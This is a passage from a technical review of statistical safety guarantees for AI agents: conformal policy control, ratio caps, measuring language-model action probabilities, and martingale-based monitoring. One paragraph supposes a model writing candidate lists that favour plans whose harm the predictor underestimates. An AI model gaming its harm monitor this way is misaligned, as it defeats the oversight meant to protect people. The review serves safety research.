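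Another experiment used a language model with 14 million parameters to design sequences of 32 symbols from an alphabet of 32. A synthetic function that imitates the design of biological molecules scored the sequences, many of which were infeasible. After each round, the researchers trained the model further on its results. Without control, the share of infeasible outputs soon passed 80%. The procedure kept that share near the chosen target, and targets above 60% gave slightly better designs than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts on infeasible sequences.

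The last comparison was with a standard method for constrained optimization, on a two-dimensional problem with a target violation rate of 40%. The standard method exceeded the target at all three levels of randomness tested. Adding conformal policy control kept the violation rate well below the target, with similar or better rewards.

These results suggest that the approximations work when violations are common and minor, but targets of 20% to 60% are far too high for serious harm. With α = 0.1% and M = 1, even the reference policy needs 999 harmless cases to pass the check. A policy with a density ratio of 33 needs about 33,000 cases, all harmless.

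### Ratio caps and other measures of divergence

Developers often limit a policy's divergence from a trusted one without calibrating the limit. Prinster and colleagues mention trust regions, which restrict the size of each policy update, and penalties on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. They object that the developer must choose a penalty weight or a divergence budget but only knows what risk is acceptable. The choice of divergence measure also matters, because measures differ greatly in how they treat rare events.

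The KL divergence from the reference policy to the deployed policy is the average natural logarithm of the density ratio over the deployed policy's actions, measured in nats. If the reference policy has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, a deployed policy within a KL limit of 5 nats can raise that chance to about 41%. The logarithm of the ratio is 12.9 when the disaster occurs, but that happens in only 41% of cases, and the remaining cases slightly lower the average. Even with a limit of 0.1 nats, the chance can rise to about 1.2%.

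Capping the density ratio at e^5, or about 148, permits a probability of only 0.015%. This cap also keeps the KL divergence to at most 5 nats, because KL divergence is the average log ratio and an average can't exceed its largest term. But a KL limit of 5 nats doesn't cap the density ratio at e^5. If the KL limit is an average over contexts, the agent can also concentrate its divergence in a few of them. For example, an average of 0.05 nats allows 5 nats in 1% of contexts and none elsewhere.

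Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of actions. A limit of 0.1 lets the probability of the one-in-a-million disaster rise to just over 10%, so it gives almost no protection against rare disasters, and a ratio cap is the better measure for them. The total variation limit is useful for common events because it stops a 30% probability from rising above 40%, while a ratio cap of 5 would let it reach 100%.

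Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) used a ratio cap to make agents safer without any calibration. A quantilizer ranks actions by estimated value and draws at random from the best fraction q of the reference policy's distribution. Each action in this top fraction becomes 1/q times as likely as under the reference policy. For any measure of harm that can't be negative, the expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times its value under the reference policy. With a uniform reference policy over twenty plans and q = 1/4, the agent chooses at random among the five plans it rates highest. This policy nearly reached the limit for a cap of 4 in the earlier example.

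The quantilizer puts as much probability as the cap allows on the best actions, so no other policy under the same cap has a higher estimated value. It doesn't need to measure harm or record outcomes, but someone has to choose q. Conformal policy control sets its limit from recorded losses, so it can permit large changes if those changes turn out to be harmless. Only the cap protects against harms that nobody recorded. At β = 5, the two-action agent could make such a harm up to 33 times as likely.

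### Widening the limit in stages

A developer could use each accepted policy as the reference for the next. Suppose the reference policy takes a useful action with a probability of one in a billion, and the developer wants the agent to take it 10% of the time. If each new policy can raise the probability by at most a factor of 10, this takes eight steps.

Several small steps require far less data than one large step. Under the earlier sample-size rule, a single step with a density ratio of 100 million and a target of 1% would need about 9.9 billion logged cases. Eight steps with a ratio of 10 each would need 990 cases per step, or about 8,000 in total, if the logs show no harm. But the agent must act under each intermediate policy to collect the next log, and those actions expose people to risk.

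The early logs also contain almost no information about the action. With 1,000 cases per step, the action is expected to appear about 0.1 times in the first six logs combined. Those steps are safe only because the action remains rare. It appears about once in the seventh log and ten times in the eighth, so nearly all the evidence arrives just before the largest absolute increase in the action's probability. If the action usually does harm, the search will probably stop there, but only after the agent has caused some harm.

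Each new step also assumes that the current reference policy has a risk of at most α. The previous step doesn't establish this, because its theorem bounds the risk only on average over logs, and by α plus a stability term. In the two-action example, 38% of logs would produce a reference policy whose risk is too high for the next step. The developer can check the new reference policy on fresh data and return to the old one if it fails. Without fresh data, only the ratio-cap inequality would remain, and its bound grows by a factor of 100 million over eight tenfold steps.

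Prinster and colleagues use the original reference policy in the clipping formula in every round and add each round's cases to the calibration data. This also widens the limit gradually. Suppose the first round in the two-action example allowed B 25.6% of the time, and the agent then made 1,000 more choices. The combined log would typically contain about 266 cases of B, 80 of them harmful. With the mixture of the two policies as the denominator, the check would allow B about 33% of the time, close to the ideal of one third.

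### Two related methods

*Risk-Controlled Post-Processing of Decision Policies* (Joshi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the opposite situation, in which the existing policy is familiar but too risky. The method keeps this policy's action unless a model predicts that a fallback action would reduce the risk by more than a threshold. It uses calibration data to set the threshold as high as the risk target allows, so the agent departs from the familiar policy as rarely as possible.

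If the fallback can never cause the harm, the expected risk stays at or below the target for exchangeable data, and the bound needs no stability term. Otherwise the expected risk may exceed the target by an amount proportional to log n/n, where n is the number of calibration cases. This second bound assumes that the cases are independent, that the fallback is safe enough on average, and that the predicted benefits of switching correspond to real ones.

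In a test on chest X-rays, the original policy took a seriously wrong action in 4% of cases. The method met a target of 2% by ordering additional tests in 6% of cases. In another test, a small language model answered multiple-choice questions and could pass them to a larger one. To reach an error rate of 30%, the method sent 48% of the questions to the larger model, while random switching had to send 63% and used about a quarter more computation.

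The method of Joshi and colleagues works without random choices or action probabilities, but it requires knowing how both actions would have turned out in every calibration case. Each X-ray came with a correct diagnosis, so the researchers could calculate the loss of any action, and they could run both language models on each question. An agent's log usually contains only the outcomes of the actions the agent took, and density ratios are meant to make up for the missing outcomes.

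In *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, Jin and Egami (2026) use randomization to handle missing outcomes. They consider a binary choice, such as whether to treat a patient, and a binary outcome. They aim to limit the probability that the policy treats someone who would have done better without treatment. Average results can hide such harm. For example, a treatment that helps 60% of people and harms the other 40% by the same amount looks beneficial on average.

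Nobody can observe the same person both with and without treatment, so no record shows directly who was harmed. Jin and Egami count a past case as potentially harmed if the person received the treatment and did badly, or didn't receive it and did well. This includes everyone the treatment would harm, along with many others. For a new person, the method counts the potentially harmed cases in the calibration data that looked at least as suitable for treatment as the new person does. It adds 1 to this count, divides by the number of calibration cases plus 1, and recommends treatment if the result is at most α. With 999 calibration cases and α = 5%, it recommends treatment if the count is at most 49.

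If a fair coin decided who got the treatment in the original experiment, the guarantee is exact for any sample size and any model of suitability. An extension uses weights to handle other known treatment probabilities. The guarantee has no stability term because the method tests each new person separately instead of choosing one policy from many. An agent's developer could apply the method to the choice between acting and doing nothing if the log contains enough random choices of both.

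The guarantee limits the probability that the policy treats a person and the treatment harms them. At α = 5%, a policy could treat 5% of people, harm all of them, and still meet the guarantee. Like the other two methods, this one limits how often harm occurs overall, but not how likely harm is once the agent has decided to act.

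## Can a language-model agent's action probabilities be measured?

Every correction so far depends on the probability that the agent would choose the action it took. A language model computes probabilities only for tokens, and a program outside the model uses them to draw one token after another. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of the whole text. An operator can record the token probabilities while the model writes, or compute them later by feeding the finished text back through the model, a method called teacher forcing. But the guarantee concerns the agent's action, and many different texts can lead to the same action.

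### From text to action

An agent can delete a file with any of several commands, and it can word each one in many ways. Its probability of deleting the file is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that lead to the deletion. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, write this sum as

π(a | h) = Σ_u π̃(u | h) × Γ(a | h, u).

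In this formula, h is the history, u is a text the model might write, and Γ is the probability that the surrounding software turns u into action a. The sum runs over every possible text, so nobody can compute it exactly for a model that writes freely. For the weighting methods they tested, the researchers replaced the sum with the probability that the model would write the action's standard name.

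The substitute can be very misleading, as in one of their logs from a text game about household tasks. The model wrote "go to garbagecan 1." when the agent was already at the garbage can, so this was not among the 29 commands the game offered. The software looked for the command that shared the most words with the model's text. Two commands tied, partly because of the stray full stop, and the software executed the first, "go to cabinet 1". The model's probability of writing "go to cabinet 1" could have been tiny, even though the software was certain to convert "go to garbagecan 1." into that action.

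A more basic problem with the logs was that the reference agents always wrote the most probable token, so their true action probabilities were 0 or 1. The agents did not choose actions at random according to the token probabilities, and overlap fails for any deployed policy that acts differently from them.

Even the substitute gave unusable ratios. Across four groups of tasks, the natural logarithm of an episode's ratio reached magnitudes between 18 and 35. A value of 18 means a ratio of about 66 million, which by the earlier sample-size rule requires 590 million logged episodes at 90% coverage. Each log contained only 256 to 744. One estimate of an average score had a magnitude of 6 × 10^20, although the average must lie between 0 and 1.

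Liu and colleagues avoid action probabilities by training a model of the environment and running the new agent inside it. They tested this method on five versions of each agent, which differed in how often a random action replaced the agent's own. The rank correlation between predicted and real performance was between 0.67 and 0.90, but the predicted levels were far off. For one agent, the method predicted a score of 0.79 when the real success rate was 25%. Such a method may help to rank agents, but it requires a model of how the environment responds, which the conformal correction was meant to avoid.

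### The reasoning dilemma

Many agents write a chain of thought before they act. This creates two different action probabilities. Writing c for the context and r for the reasoning, they are P(a | c, r), the probability of the action once the reasoning is finished, and

P(a | c) = Σ_r P(r | c) × P(a | c, r),

the probability before the reasoning begins.

Suppose half of an agent's possible chains of thought end in a decision to delete a file and half in a decision to keep it. The probability of deletion is 50% before the agent reasons, but might be 99.9% or 0.1% afterwards, depending on which chain it wrote. *Flipping Against All Odds* (Xiao, Zenn et al., 2025) points out that a model's output probabilities after a chain of thought reflect only the probability given that chain. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De et al., 2026) avoids measuring probabilities after the reasoning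 because the text may already have committed the model to a choice.

A developer who counts the reasoning as part of the context can easily measure P(a | c, r). But the action is nearly certain given the reasoning, so overlap almost fails. If the reference policy's reasoning ended in a decision to keep the file and the deployed policy deletes it, the density ratio can reach 1,000. The deployed policy may also reason differently, and then the contexts differ between the log and the deployment and no longer cancel in the density ratio.

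Leaving the reasoning out restores the randomness, but the sum over all chains of thought is as intractable as the sum over texts. The developer can estimate it by running the agent many times on the same context and counting its actions. For an action with a probability of 0.1%, this takes about 100,000 runs for a standard error of a tenth of the true value, and the developer needs such an estimate for every logged context. With only 1,000 runs, there is a 37% chance that the action never appears, which makes the estimated probability zero and the ratio infinite.

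Sorting the chains of thought by their stated conclusions is an unreliable shortcut, because the model's action can contradict its conclusion. In one shopping task logged by Liu and colleagues, the model wrote that the results did not match its goal, then bought the product anyway and received the full reward.

The developer could also treat the reasoning and the action as one long action. The ratio of the two policies' probabilities for the complete text is then a valid weight, and the developer can compute both probabilities if the system draws tokens directly from the model's distribution. But this ratio can become extreme when the text is long. If the deployed policy's log ratio averages only 0.01 per token, a text of 2,000 tokens has an average log ratio of 20, or a ratio of 485 million. Most of that difference may come from wording that doesn't affect what the agent does.

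### A test on complete responses

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested weights for complete responses on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing language models. One of the five policies they compared was a copy of the policy that wrote the logged responses. The copy should give every response the same probability as the original, so every density ratio should be 1 and the effective sample size should be 100% of the log. The effective sample size was 26%, which implies that the weights had a standard deviation 1.7 times their mean.

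For policies that really differed, the effective sample size could fall below 1% of the log. The researchers therefore smoothed the weights until the effective sample size rose above 80%, then used them to estimate each policy's average quality. The estimates put pairs of policies in the right order only 47% of the time, about as often as a coin flip would. Generating new responses from each policy and scoring them with a calibrated judge model gave the right order 94% of the time.

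To explain the failure, Landesberg and Narayan derive a lower limit on the standard error of such weighted estimates. Take the set of responses that are typical of the deployed policy, and let α be the probability that the deployed policy writes one of them and β the probability that the reference policy does. (This α is unrelated to the failure rate.) Then

standard error ≥ (σα / √(βn)) × √(1 + χ²),

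where n is the number of logged responses, σ is the smallest standard deviation of the outcome for any response in the set, and χ² measures how differently the two policies spread their probability within the set. If the reference policy rarely writes typical responses, β is small and the limit is high. Smoothing the weights can't help, because it adds no new responses of the right kind.

The researchers defined "typical" so that α is 0.9. For the policies that differed from the original, β was between 19% and 49%, and the standard error was at least 24 to 61 times what it would be without weighting. With 4,961 responses, a factor of 24 gives a standard error of about a third of σ. In the formula, β accounts for a factor of only 1.3 to 2.1. Most of the inflation would therefore have to come from χ², and a developer who checks only how often the log contains typical responses could miss it.

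The limit concerns average quality, but the same shortage of relevant cases affects conformal margins. Weighted conformal prediction with the true ratios would often return an infinite margin, which at least reveals the problem. Smoothing the weights may make the margin finite, but the guarantee then no longer holds. Landesberg and Narayan expect weighting to still work for short outputs, nearly identical policies and choices among tools.

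### Why the same model gives different probabilities

Landesberg and Narayan attribute the copy's poor result to unreliable teacher forcing. Reinforcement learning researchers have found a similar problem, called training-inference mismatch. Developers usually generate text with one program, built for speed, and compute training updates with another. The two programs can give the same token different probabilities even when they run the same model.

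*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) measured the gap in training runs with a model of 1.7 billion parameters. The average gap was small, but the largest in a batch could reach about 1.0 in log probability, a factor of 2.7 in probability. With a larger model, the two programs sometimes disagreed about which token was most probable. Computers round after each arithmetic operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total. The order may depend on how many requests the program handles at once, so other users' requests can slightly change an agent's probabilities.

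The disagreement is often worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. A small rounding error can change which sub-networks the model uses. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, found that the gap was close to zero in an ordinary model, while mixture-of-experts models had rare but very large disagreements. They measured the gap as ε, the difference between the two programs' log-odds for a token. If the training program gives the token probability p, the ratio of the two probabilities is

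p + (1 − p) × e^ε.

For ε = 1, the ratio is 1.02 when p is 99% but 2.5 when p is 10%. The same disagreement therefore distorts the probabilities of unlikely tokens much more than those of likely ones. This is a problem for a safety guarantee, because a rare action usually depends on at least one unlikely token.

Rounding is only one of the causes that Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, identify:

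| Cause | What goes wrong | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding | Two programs compute different probabilities | Use matching code or higher precision |
| Top-p sampling and similar processing | The recorded distribution is not the one that drew the token | Record the distribution that drew the token |
| Retokenization | The saved text splits into different tokens when someone scores it | Save the tokens themselves |
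| Outdated weights | An older version of the model wrote the text | Synchronize the two copies more often |
| Filtered responses | The log favors some outcomes over others | Select responses without regard to their outcomes |

Top-p sampling can cause large errors if the log records unprocessed probabilities. The method keeps only the most probable tokens, just enough to reach a total probability of p, and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. If the retained tokens hold 90% of the probability at each of fifty positions, the text's true probability is 194 times the unprocessed figure. Discarded tokens have a true probability of zero, so the log can also show overlap where there is none.

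The available fixes can make token probabilities exact. The engine in the zero-mismatch study shares its model code with the training program and always adds numbers in the same order, so the two produce bit-for-bit identical probabilities, with some loss of speed. In one experiment with a mixture-of-experts model, the training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 under the ordinary engine but rose to 0.753 under the matched one. Nothing else differed between the runs, so small numerical errors were enough to make the training fail.

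Other remedies are less useful for guarantees. Yu and colleagues limit the largest ratios, because exact reweighting is unbiased but lets a few tokens dominate. The small bias this introduces may be worth accepting in training, but a conformal guarantee with limited ratios no longer holds at exactly the stated rate. A developer who wants exact weights should record each probability when the draw is made. Computing the deployed policy's probabilities on old contexts also requires an engine whose results don't depend on other requests. None of these methods gives the probability of an action that many different texts can cause.

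### Telling a model to randomize

A simpler idea is to tell the model which probabilities to use. If an agent could follow the instruction "choose each option with probability 1/4", the developer would know its action probabilities without inspecting any tokens.

Gu and colleagues tested this with a security patrol that must inspect one of four servers. They explained in the prompt that each server should have an equal chance of inspection, so that an attacker could not exploit a pattern, and ran the prompt 1,024 times on each of three Gemini models. If the patrol chooses uniformly, an attack on any server succeeds 75% of the time, and no patrol can do better against an attacker who knows its frequencies. Against the models, an attacker who always chose the server inspected least often would have succeeded between 96.6% and 99.9% of the time, depending on the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected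 one server in 70% of runs and another in only 0.1%.

If a deployed policy always chose the neglected server, the density ratio would be about 1,000 instead of 4. At 90% coverage, the sample-size rule would then give about 9,000 cases instead of 36.

The failure occurs in more than one family of models. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) asked 11 models for random numbers from 15 distributions, with 1,000 separate requests for each distribution. Ten of the models failed the statistical test on every distribution. Models did somewhat better when they wrote all 1,000 numbers in one response, but even the best passed on only 40% of the distributions. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models choices among equivalent options, with reasoning switched off.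 One option received up to 97% of the choices when the ideal share was 25%.

Changing the settings or the wording only partly helps. Gu and colleagues raised the temperature, which flattens the token probabilities, but the choices stayed biased and the models began to produce invalid answers. Training after pretraining may partly cause the bias. When asked for a random digit without reasoning, the reasoning version of OLMo 3 put 69% of its probability on a single digit, while the base model put no more than 14% on any digit.

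Xiao and colleagues asked language models to simulate coin flips with 101 different probabilities of heads. For Llama 3.1, the average error was about 20 percentage points. They reduced it to 6 with rejection sampling, in which they supplied a proposed flip and asked the model only whether to accept it. An error of 6 points is still too large when the intended probability is 1%.

Weighting could correct for a known bias, but the bias depends on details of the prompt. Gu and colleagues asked a model to choose randomly among four directions and "fire", and the option it chose most often changed when they reordered the list. A developer who measured the bias on one prompt could not rely on that measurement for a different prompt.

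The same models do much better when the prompt supplies the randomness. Gu and colleagues gave them a random number between 0 and 1 and asked for a draw from a given distribution. The model can then assign each option a segment of the interval and pick the option whose segment contains the number. Among the Qwen3 models, those with at least 4 billion parameters passed the statistical test for random digits, and those with at least 8 billion also passed for a normal distribution. So the models could apply the distributions and failed only at producing the randomness.

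Letting the model write and run its own code to generate random numbers can be unreliable. In one setup, the code environment reset its random number generator for every call, so it kept returning the same number. Telling the model to use the current time as a starting value fixed this for the stronger models, but nearly simultaneous calls could still give similar results. Gu and colleagues suggest an external sampler that keeps its state between calls.

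### How wrong probabilities reduce coverage

Lihua Lei and Emmanuel Candès (2021), in *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects*, bound the damage that wrong weights can do. Let w be the true density ratio and ŵ the estimated one, scaled so that both average 1 under the reference policy. If the estimate doesn't use the calibration data, then

coverage ≥ 1 − α − ½ E|ŵ − w|,

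where the average E is over cases from the reference policy.

Weights that are wrong for the deployed policy are correct for some other policy, and the bound holds at the stated rate under that policy. The bound's failure rates under the two policies can differ by at most the total variation distance between their distributions of cases, which is half the average absolute difference between the two sets of weights.

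In the earlier two-action example, the reference policy takes B with probability 0.1 and the deployed policy takes it with probability 0.9. Suppose the log wrongly lists the reference probability of B as 0.2. The developer then computes ratios of 4.5 for B and 0.125 for A. After scaling, these become 8 and 0.22, which are the correct ratios for a policy that takes B 80% of the time. That policy differs from the deployed one by 10 percentage points in total variation distance, so the nominal 90% guarantee ensures only 80% coverage.

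An instruction to randomize can do more harm. If the developer tells the reference agent to take B 10% of the time but it does so only 1% of the time, the weights are correct for a policy that takes B 45% of the time. The guaranteed coverage then falls from 90% to 45%.

Small token errors can also add up over a long text. Suppose the log ratio of each token has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The guarantee then loses up to 4 percentage points for a text of 100 tokens, 13 points for 1,000 tokens and 38 points for 10,000. In Landesberg and Narayan's test, the copied policy had an effective sample size of 26%, which would correspond to a loss of up to 44 points if its errors were normally distributed on the log scale.

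These are worst cases. An error that multiplies every weight by the same factor cancels out, and random errors unrelated to harm would have little effect in a large log. But the developer can't assume the errors are unrelated to harm, because token mismatches affect improbable choices most.

### Drawing the action outside the model

The most practical remedy is to have a separate program make the final choice instead of the language model. The model proposes a short list of actions and may give each one a score. The program turns any scores into probabilities, applies any minimum probability that forced exploration requires, and draws one action with its own random number generator. It saves the context, the list, all the probabilities and the result. The software should also correct invalid commands and merge duplicates before the draw, so that it executes the action it drew.

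A short list of actions isn't enough if nobody records their probabilities. Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, studied a health coach whose choices they reduced to four tool options and two response styles. They had no recorded probabilities, so they estimated them afterwards with classifiers. For the tool choice, the calibration error, which is the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, was 0.157. The pilot had only seven users and 280 rated responses, which made estimation even harder. An external sampler would have supplied the exact probabilities without any need to estimate them.

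A developer can calibrate a language-model agent even without knowing its action probabilities, provided that some of the logged actions were forced. Liu and colleagues' tests used a suitable program, which sometimes replaced the agent's action with a uniform draw from the permitted ones. Suppose there are always twenty permitted actions and the program records which decisions it forced. The developer runs the deployed agent once, with fresh reasoning, on the context of each forced decision, and keeps the case only if the agent chooses the action that the program drew.

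A match has a probability of 1/20 in every context, whatever the agent prefers. The kept cases therefore have the same mix of contexts and actions as the deployed agent's own decisions, and ordinary split conformal prediction applies to them. The developer only has to sample from the agent, which avoids the reasoning dilemma. At 90% coverage, a finite margin requires nine kept cases, or about 180 forced decisions on average. If the program forces a tenth of all decisions, the log must contain about 1,800 decisions, as in the earlier calculation for forced exploration. Contexts must still arise in the same way in the log and in deployment, so the method suits single decisions better than long tasks.

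An external sampler makes the draw exact, but not the process that produced the list. With a model-written list L, the probability of a case contains the factors

P(L | c) × π(a | c, L).

The sampler records the second factor. The first is the probability that the model writes this particular list, which is as hard to compute as the probability of any other text. This factor cancels only if the same model writes the lists in the same way during calibration and deployment. Otherwise, under the bound by Lei and Candès, a total variation distance of 15 percentage points between the distributions of old and new lists can lower the guaranteed coverage from 90% to 75%. If the new model writes only lists that the old one never would, the distance is 100 points and the bound no longer guarantees any coverage.

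The model can also make its real choice while writing the list. It might consider a thousand plans and list the twenty whose harm the predictor underestimates most. A uniform draw would then still select one of those twenty. Calibration data from the same list-writing process would include the resulting failures and widen the margin, but data from an earlier process that did less search for each list would not. To keep the first factor fixed, the developer therefore has to freeze the model that writes the list, its instructions and the amount of search it may do.

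A similar condition applies after the draw. If the sampler selects a plan such as "clean up the old files", a language model then turns it into commands. The recorded probability is the probability of selecting the plan, and the commands are treated as part of the environment response. The correction remains valid if the same system carries out plans the same way during calibration and deployment. Using a better model for that step would change the response, even if every recorded probability stayed the same.

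## Which assumptions does the agent's randomness leave untouched?

Suppose an external sampler draws every action and saves its exact probability. Prinster and colleagues argue in their work on conformal policy control that the agent's choice of policy is then the only difference between past and future data. They add a condition in a footnote: "If we assume the environment is stationary."

The density ratio is the right weight only if nothing else about a case has become more or less likely since calibration. Otherwise, the correct weight is proportional to

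[P_dep(c) / P_ref(c)] × [π_act(a | c) / π_ref(a | c)] × [P_dep(y | c, a) / P_ref(y | c, a)] × [1 / r(c, a, y)].

P_ref and P_dep describe the environment during calibration and deployment, π_act is the policy the agent actually follows in deployment, and r is the probability that the log records the outcome. The sampler's records determine only the second factor, and only if π_act is the policy the developer evaluated.

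| Condition | How a failure enters the formula | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Contexts arise as before | The first factor varies between cases | New contexts, even before the agent acts |
| The evaluated policy is the one that acts | π_act differs from π_dep | Replays of saved inputs |
| The environment responds as before | The third factor depends on the outcome | New outcomes of the actions taken |
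| The log doesn't favor some outcomes | r depends on y | Random audits |
| Decisions don't affect each other's outcomes | Cases no longer have separate weights | Randomization tests of suspected links |

The formula also assumes that c includes everything that influenced both the action and the outcome. Saved probabilities help most when this assumption fails.

### Information missing from the log

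An agent often sees information that its log doesn't record, such as a web page that has since changed. Suppose a hidden signal is equally likely to be good or bad. The agent takes a risky action with probability 0.9 if the signal is good and 0.1 if it is bad. The action causes harm 20% of the time when the signal is bad and never when it is good. A policy that always took the action would meet a bad signal half the time, so its risk of harm would be 10%.

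In a typical log of 1,000 decisions, the agent takes the action 450 times with a good signal and 50 times with a bad one, and ten of those 50 actions cause harm. Without the saved probabilities, a developer would have to re-estimate them from the recorded context, which gives 0.5. Each harmful case then has a weight of 1/0.5 = 2, so the estimated risk of always taking the action is 10 × 2/1,000 = 2%. With the sampler's probability of 0.1, each harmful case has a weight of 1/0.1 = 10, and the estimate is 10 × 10/1,000 = 10%, which is correct.

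The error also affects a conformal bound. With the re-estimated probabilities, the bound "no harm" appears to hold 98% of the time and so meets a 95% target, but it would actually fail 10% of the time. With the true probabilities, the harmful cases have about 10% of the total weight, so the method can't rule out harm at the 95% level.

The usual checks don't detect the problem. The re-estimated probability is calibrated, because the agent does take the action in half of all cases, and the density ratios average 1, as they should. More data won't help either, since a log of a million decisions would still give 2%. Taufiq makes the general point that hidden influences can leave the effect of an action unknown even with infinite data.

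Saved probabilities are enough here because the new policy ignores the signal. If it used the signal, the developer would have to run it on the old signals, which no longer exist. The weight of the new case also depends on its signal, but the developer can safely assume the largest possible ratio, 10. Saving the agent's complete input avoids both problems.

### Limits on the effect of hidden information

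If the agent's action probabilities were not saved, a developer can assume a limit on how strongly hidden information affected its choices. In *Sensitivity Analysis of Individual Treatment Effects*, Jin, Ren and Candès (2021) assume that learning the hidden information multiplies or divides the odds of an action by at most a factor Γ. The odds are the probability of taking the action divided by the probability of not taking it. In the example, the odds are 1 given only the recorded context, 9 with a good signal and 1/9 with a bad one, so Γ = 9.

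Let e be the probability of the action given the recorded context, and p its overall frequency. For a policy that always takes the action, the true weight of a logged case, scaled to average 1, lies between

p × (1 + (1 − e)/(Γe)) and p × (1 + Γ(1 − e)/e).

With e = p = 0.5 and Γ = 9, these limits are 0.56 and 5. Multiplying the 2% harm rate by 5 gives 10%, which equals the true risk because the example is the worst case that Γ = 9 allows.

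The conformal version must allow for the worst combination of weights. For each candidate margin, it gives the smallest possible weight to calibration cases with errors inside the margin, and the largest possible weight to cases with errors outside it and to the new case. It returns the smallest margin for which the cases inside have a 1 − α share of the total weight. The guarantee is exact if the true weights lie within the limits.

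This protection makes the bounds much wider. For a 90% target with e = p = 0.5, the margin rises from the 90th percentile of the errors to about the 95th for Γ = 2 and the 99th for Γ = 9. Jin and colleagues tested the method in simulations where the hidden information was nearly as harmful as the limit allowed. Coverage stayed above the target for every Γ they tried, from 1 to 5.

However, a developer can't determine from the log how large Γ should be. Jin and colleagues note that observational data can't be used to test for hidden influences, so they report the smallest Γ at which a conclusion fails. In data on an intervention to change students' mindsets, the evidence of a benefit survived Γ = 2 for 7.2% of the students. In the example with the hidden signal, the claim that "no harm" holds 95% of the time survives up to Γ = 4. A developer might wrongly consider a fourfold change in the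 odds implausible.

Even if the true value later falls outside the interval, this may not show that Γ was too small. According to *A Systematic Review of Conformal Inference Procedures for Treatment Effect Estimation* (2025), such a result may be an ordinary miss or a sign that the hidden influence was stronger than Γ allowed.

### Outcomes that never reach the log

Suppose an action causes harm 10% of the time, but half of the harmful cases go unreported and never reach the log. Out of 1,000 cases, the log then contains 900 harmless and 50 harmful ones, so the harm rate appears to be 5.3%. Knowing the exact action probabilities can't correct this, because whether a case is logged depends on what happened after the agent acted.

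The developer can also use the method of Jin and colleagues here, since their theorem allows any limits on the weights. The developer would have to assume how much less likely the log is to record a harmful case than a harmless one. If they assume a factor of 2, each harmful case could count double, which raises the estimate to the correct 10%.

A random audit replaces this assumption with a known probability. The developer could select 5% of all decisions at random and investigate what each one caused, whether or not anyone complained. The recording probability is then the same for every outcome, so it cancels out. A finite bound at 95% coverage needs at least 19 audited cases, which takes about 380 decisions at this rate, and the investigations may be expensive. An audit done after a week would miss harm that takes a year to appear.

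### Changes in contexts and responses

A developer can compare new contexts with old ones before the agent acts, but a change in how the environment responds to actions is harder to detect because it appears only in new outcomes. Suppose a software update makes action B cause harm 10 percentage points more often. The risk rises by only one percentage point under a reference policy that takes B 10% of the time, which is easy to miss, but by nine points under a deployed policy that takes B 90% of the time.

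Exact density ratios can't correct for either kind of change. As with wrong weights, coverage can fall by up to the total variation distance between the expected and actual distributions of cases. The developer can only assume a value for that distance.

For gradual change, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, give more weight to cases that probably resemble the new one, such as recent cases. They prove that

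coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ w̃_i × d_TV(R(Z), R(Z^i)).

Z is the full sequence of cases, Z^i is the same sequence with case i and the new case swapped, and R turns a sequence into its list of prediction errors. The weights w̃_i, including one for the new case, sum to 1. If the cases are independent, each distance is at most twice the total variation distance between case i and the new case.

For example, suppose the distribution moves by at most 0.01 percentage points per case. With 1,000 equally weighted cases, coverage could fall by up to 10 points. If each case instead counts 1% less than the one after it, coverage could fall by only up to 2 points, but the effective sample size drops to about 200. The new case also has 1% of the total weight, so the margin is infinite for any failure rate below 1%, no matter how long the log is.

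The bound depends only on changes in the errors. This matters for agents because their contexts may change constantly without affecting how well the model predicts harm. In a test on Australian electricity data, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90% target for long periods, while the weighted method's coverage stayed close to the target.

Barber and colleagues warn that the result is meaningless if the distances are large, and that nobody can tell in advance whether coverage will be too high or too low. The developer must also fix the weights before seeing the data, whereas density ratios depend on the logged actions. The theorem extends to such weights if the distances are conditional on the weights, but *Drift-Aware Spectral Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Streaming Data* (2026) points out that a single stream of data isn't enough to compute those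 distances.

### Monitoring by betting

A developer can also monitor the agent and stop it when the assumptions appear to fail. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal martingales for this. A martingale is a process that neither rises nor falls on average, like a gambler's wealth in a fair game.

For each new outcome, the method calculates a p-value, the share of the total weight on errors larger than the new one, with random tie-breaking. If the environment response is unchanged and the density ratios are correct, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. An imaginary gambler bets that they are not equally likely, and each bet multiplies the stake by 1 + ε(p − 0.5), where ε is −1, 0 or 1. With ε = −1, a very large error multiplies the stake by almost 1.5, while a very small one nearly halves it.

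If the assumptions hold, the probability that the gambler's wealth ever reaches c times its starting value is at most 1/c. An alarm set at c = 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of going off falsely, however long the monitoring lasts. But even if every bet wins the maximum, the alarm needs at least 12 outcomes to go off.

In practice, detection takes longer. On three data sets where the relation between features and outcomes changed, the average delay was between 116 and 190 outcomes. An earlier method that tracks coverage failures directly took between 537 and 803 with the same limit on false alarms. An agent could still do considerable harm in 116 decisions, so monitoring limits the damage from a broken assumption but doesn't restore the original guarantee.

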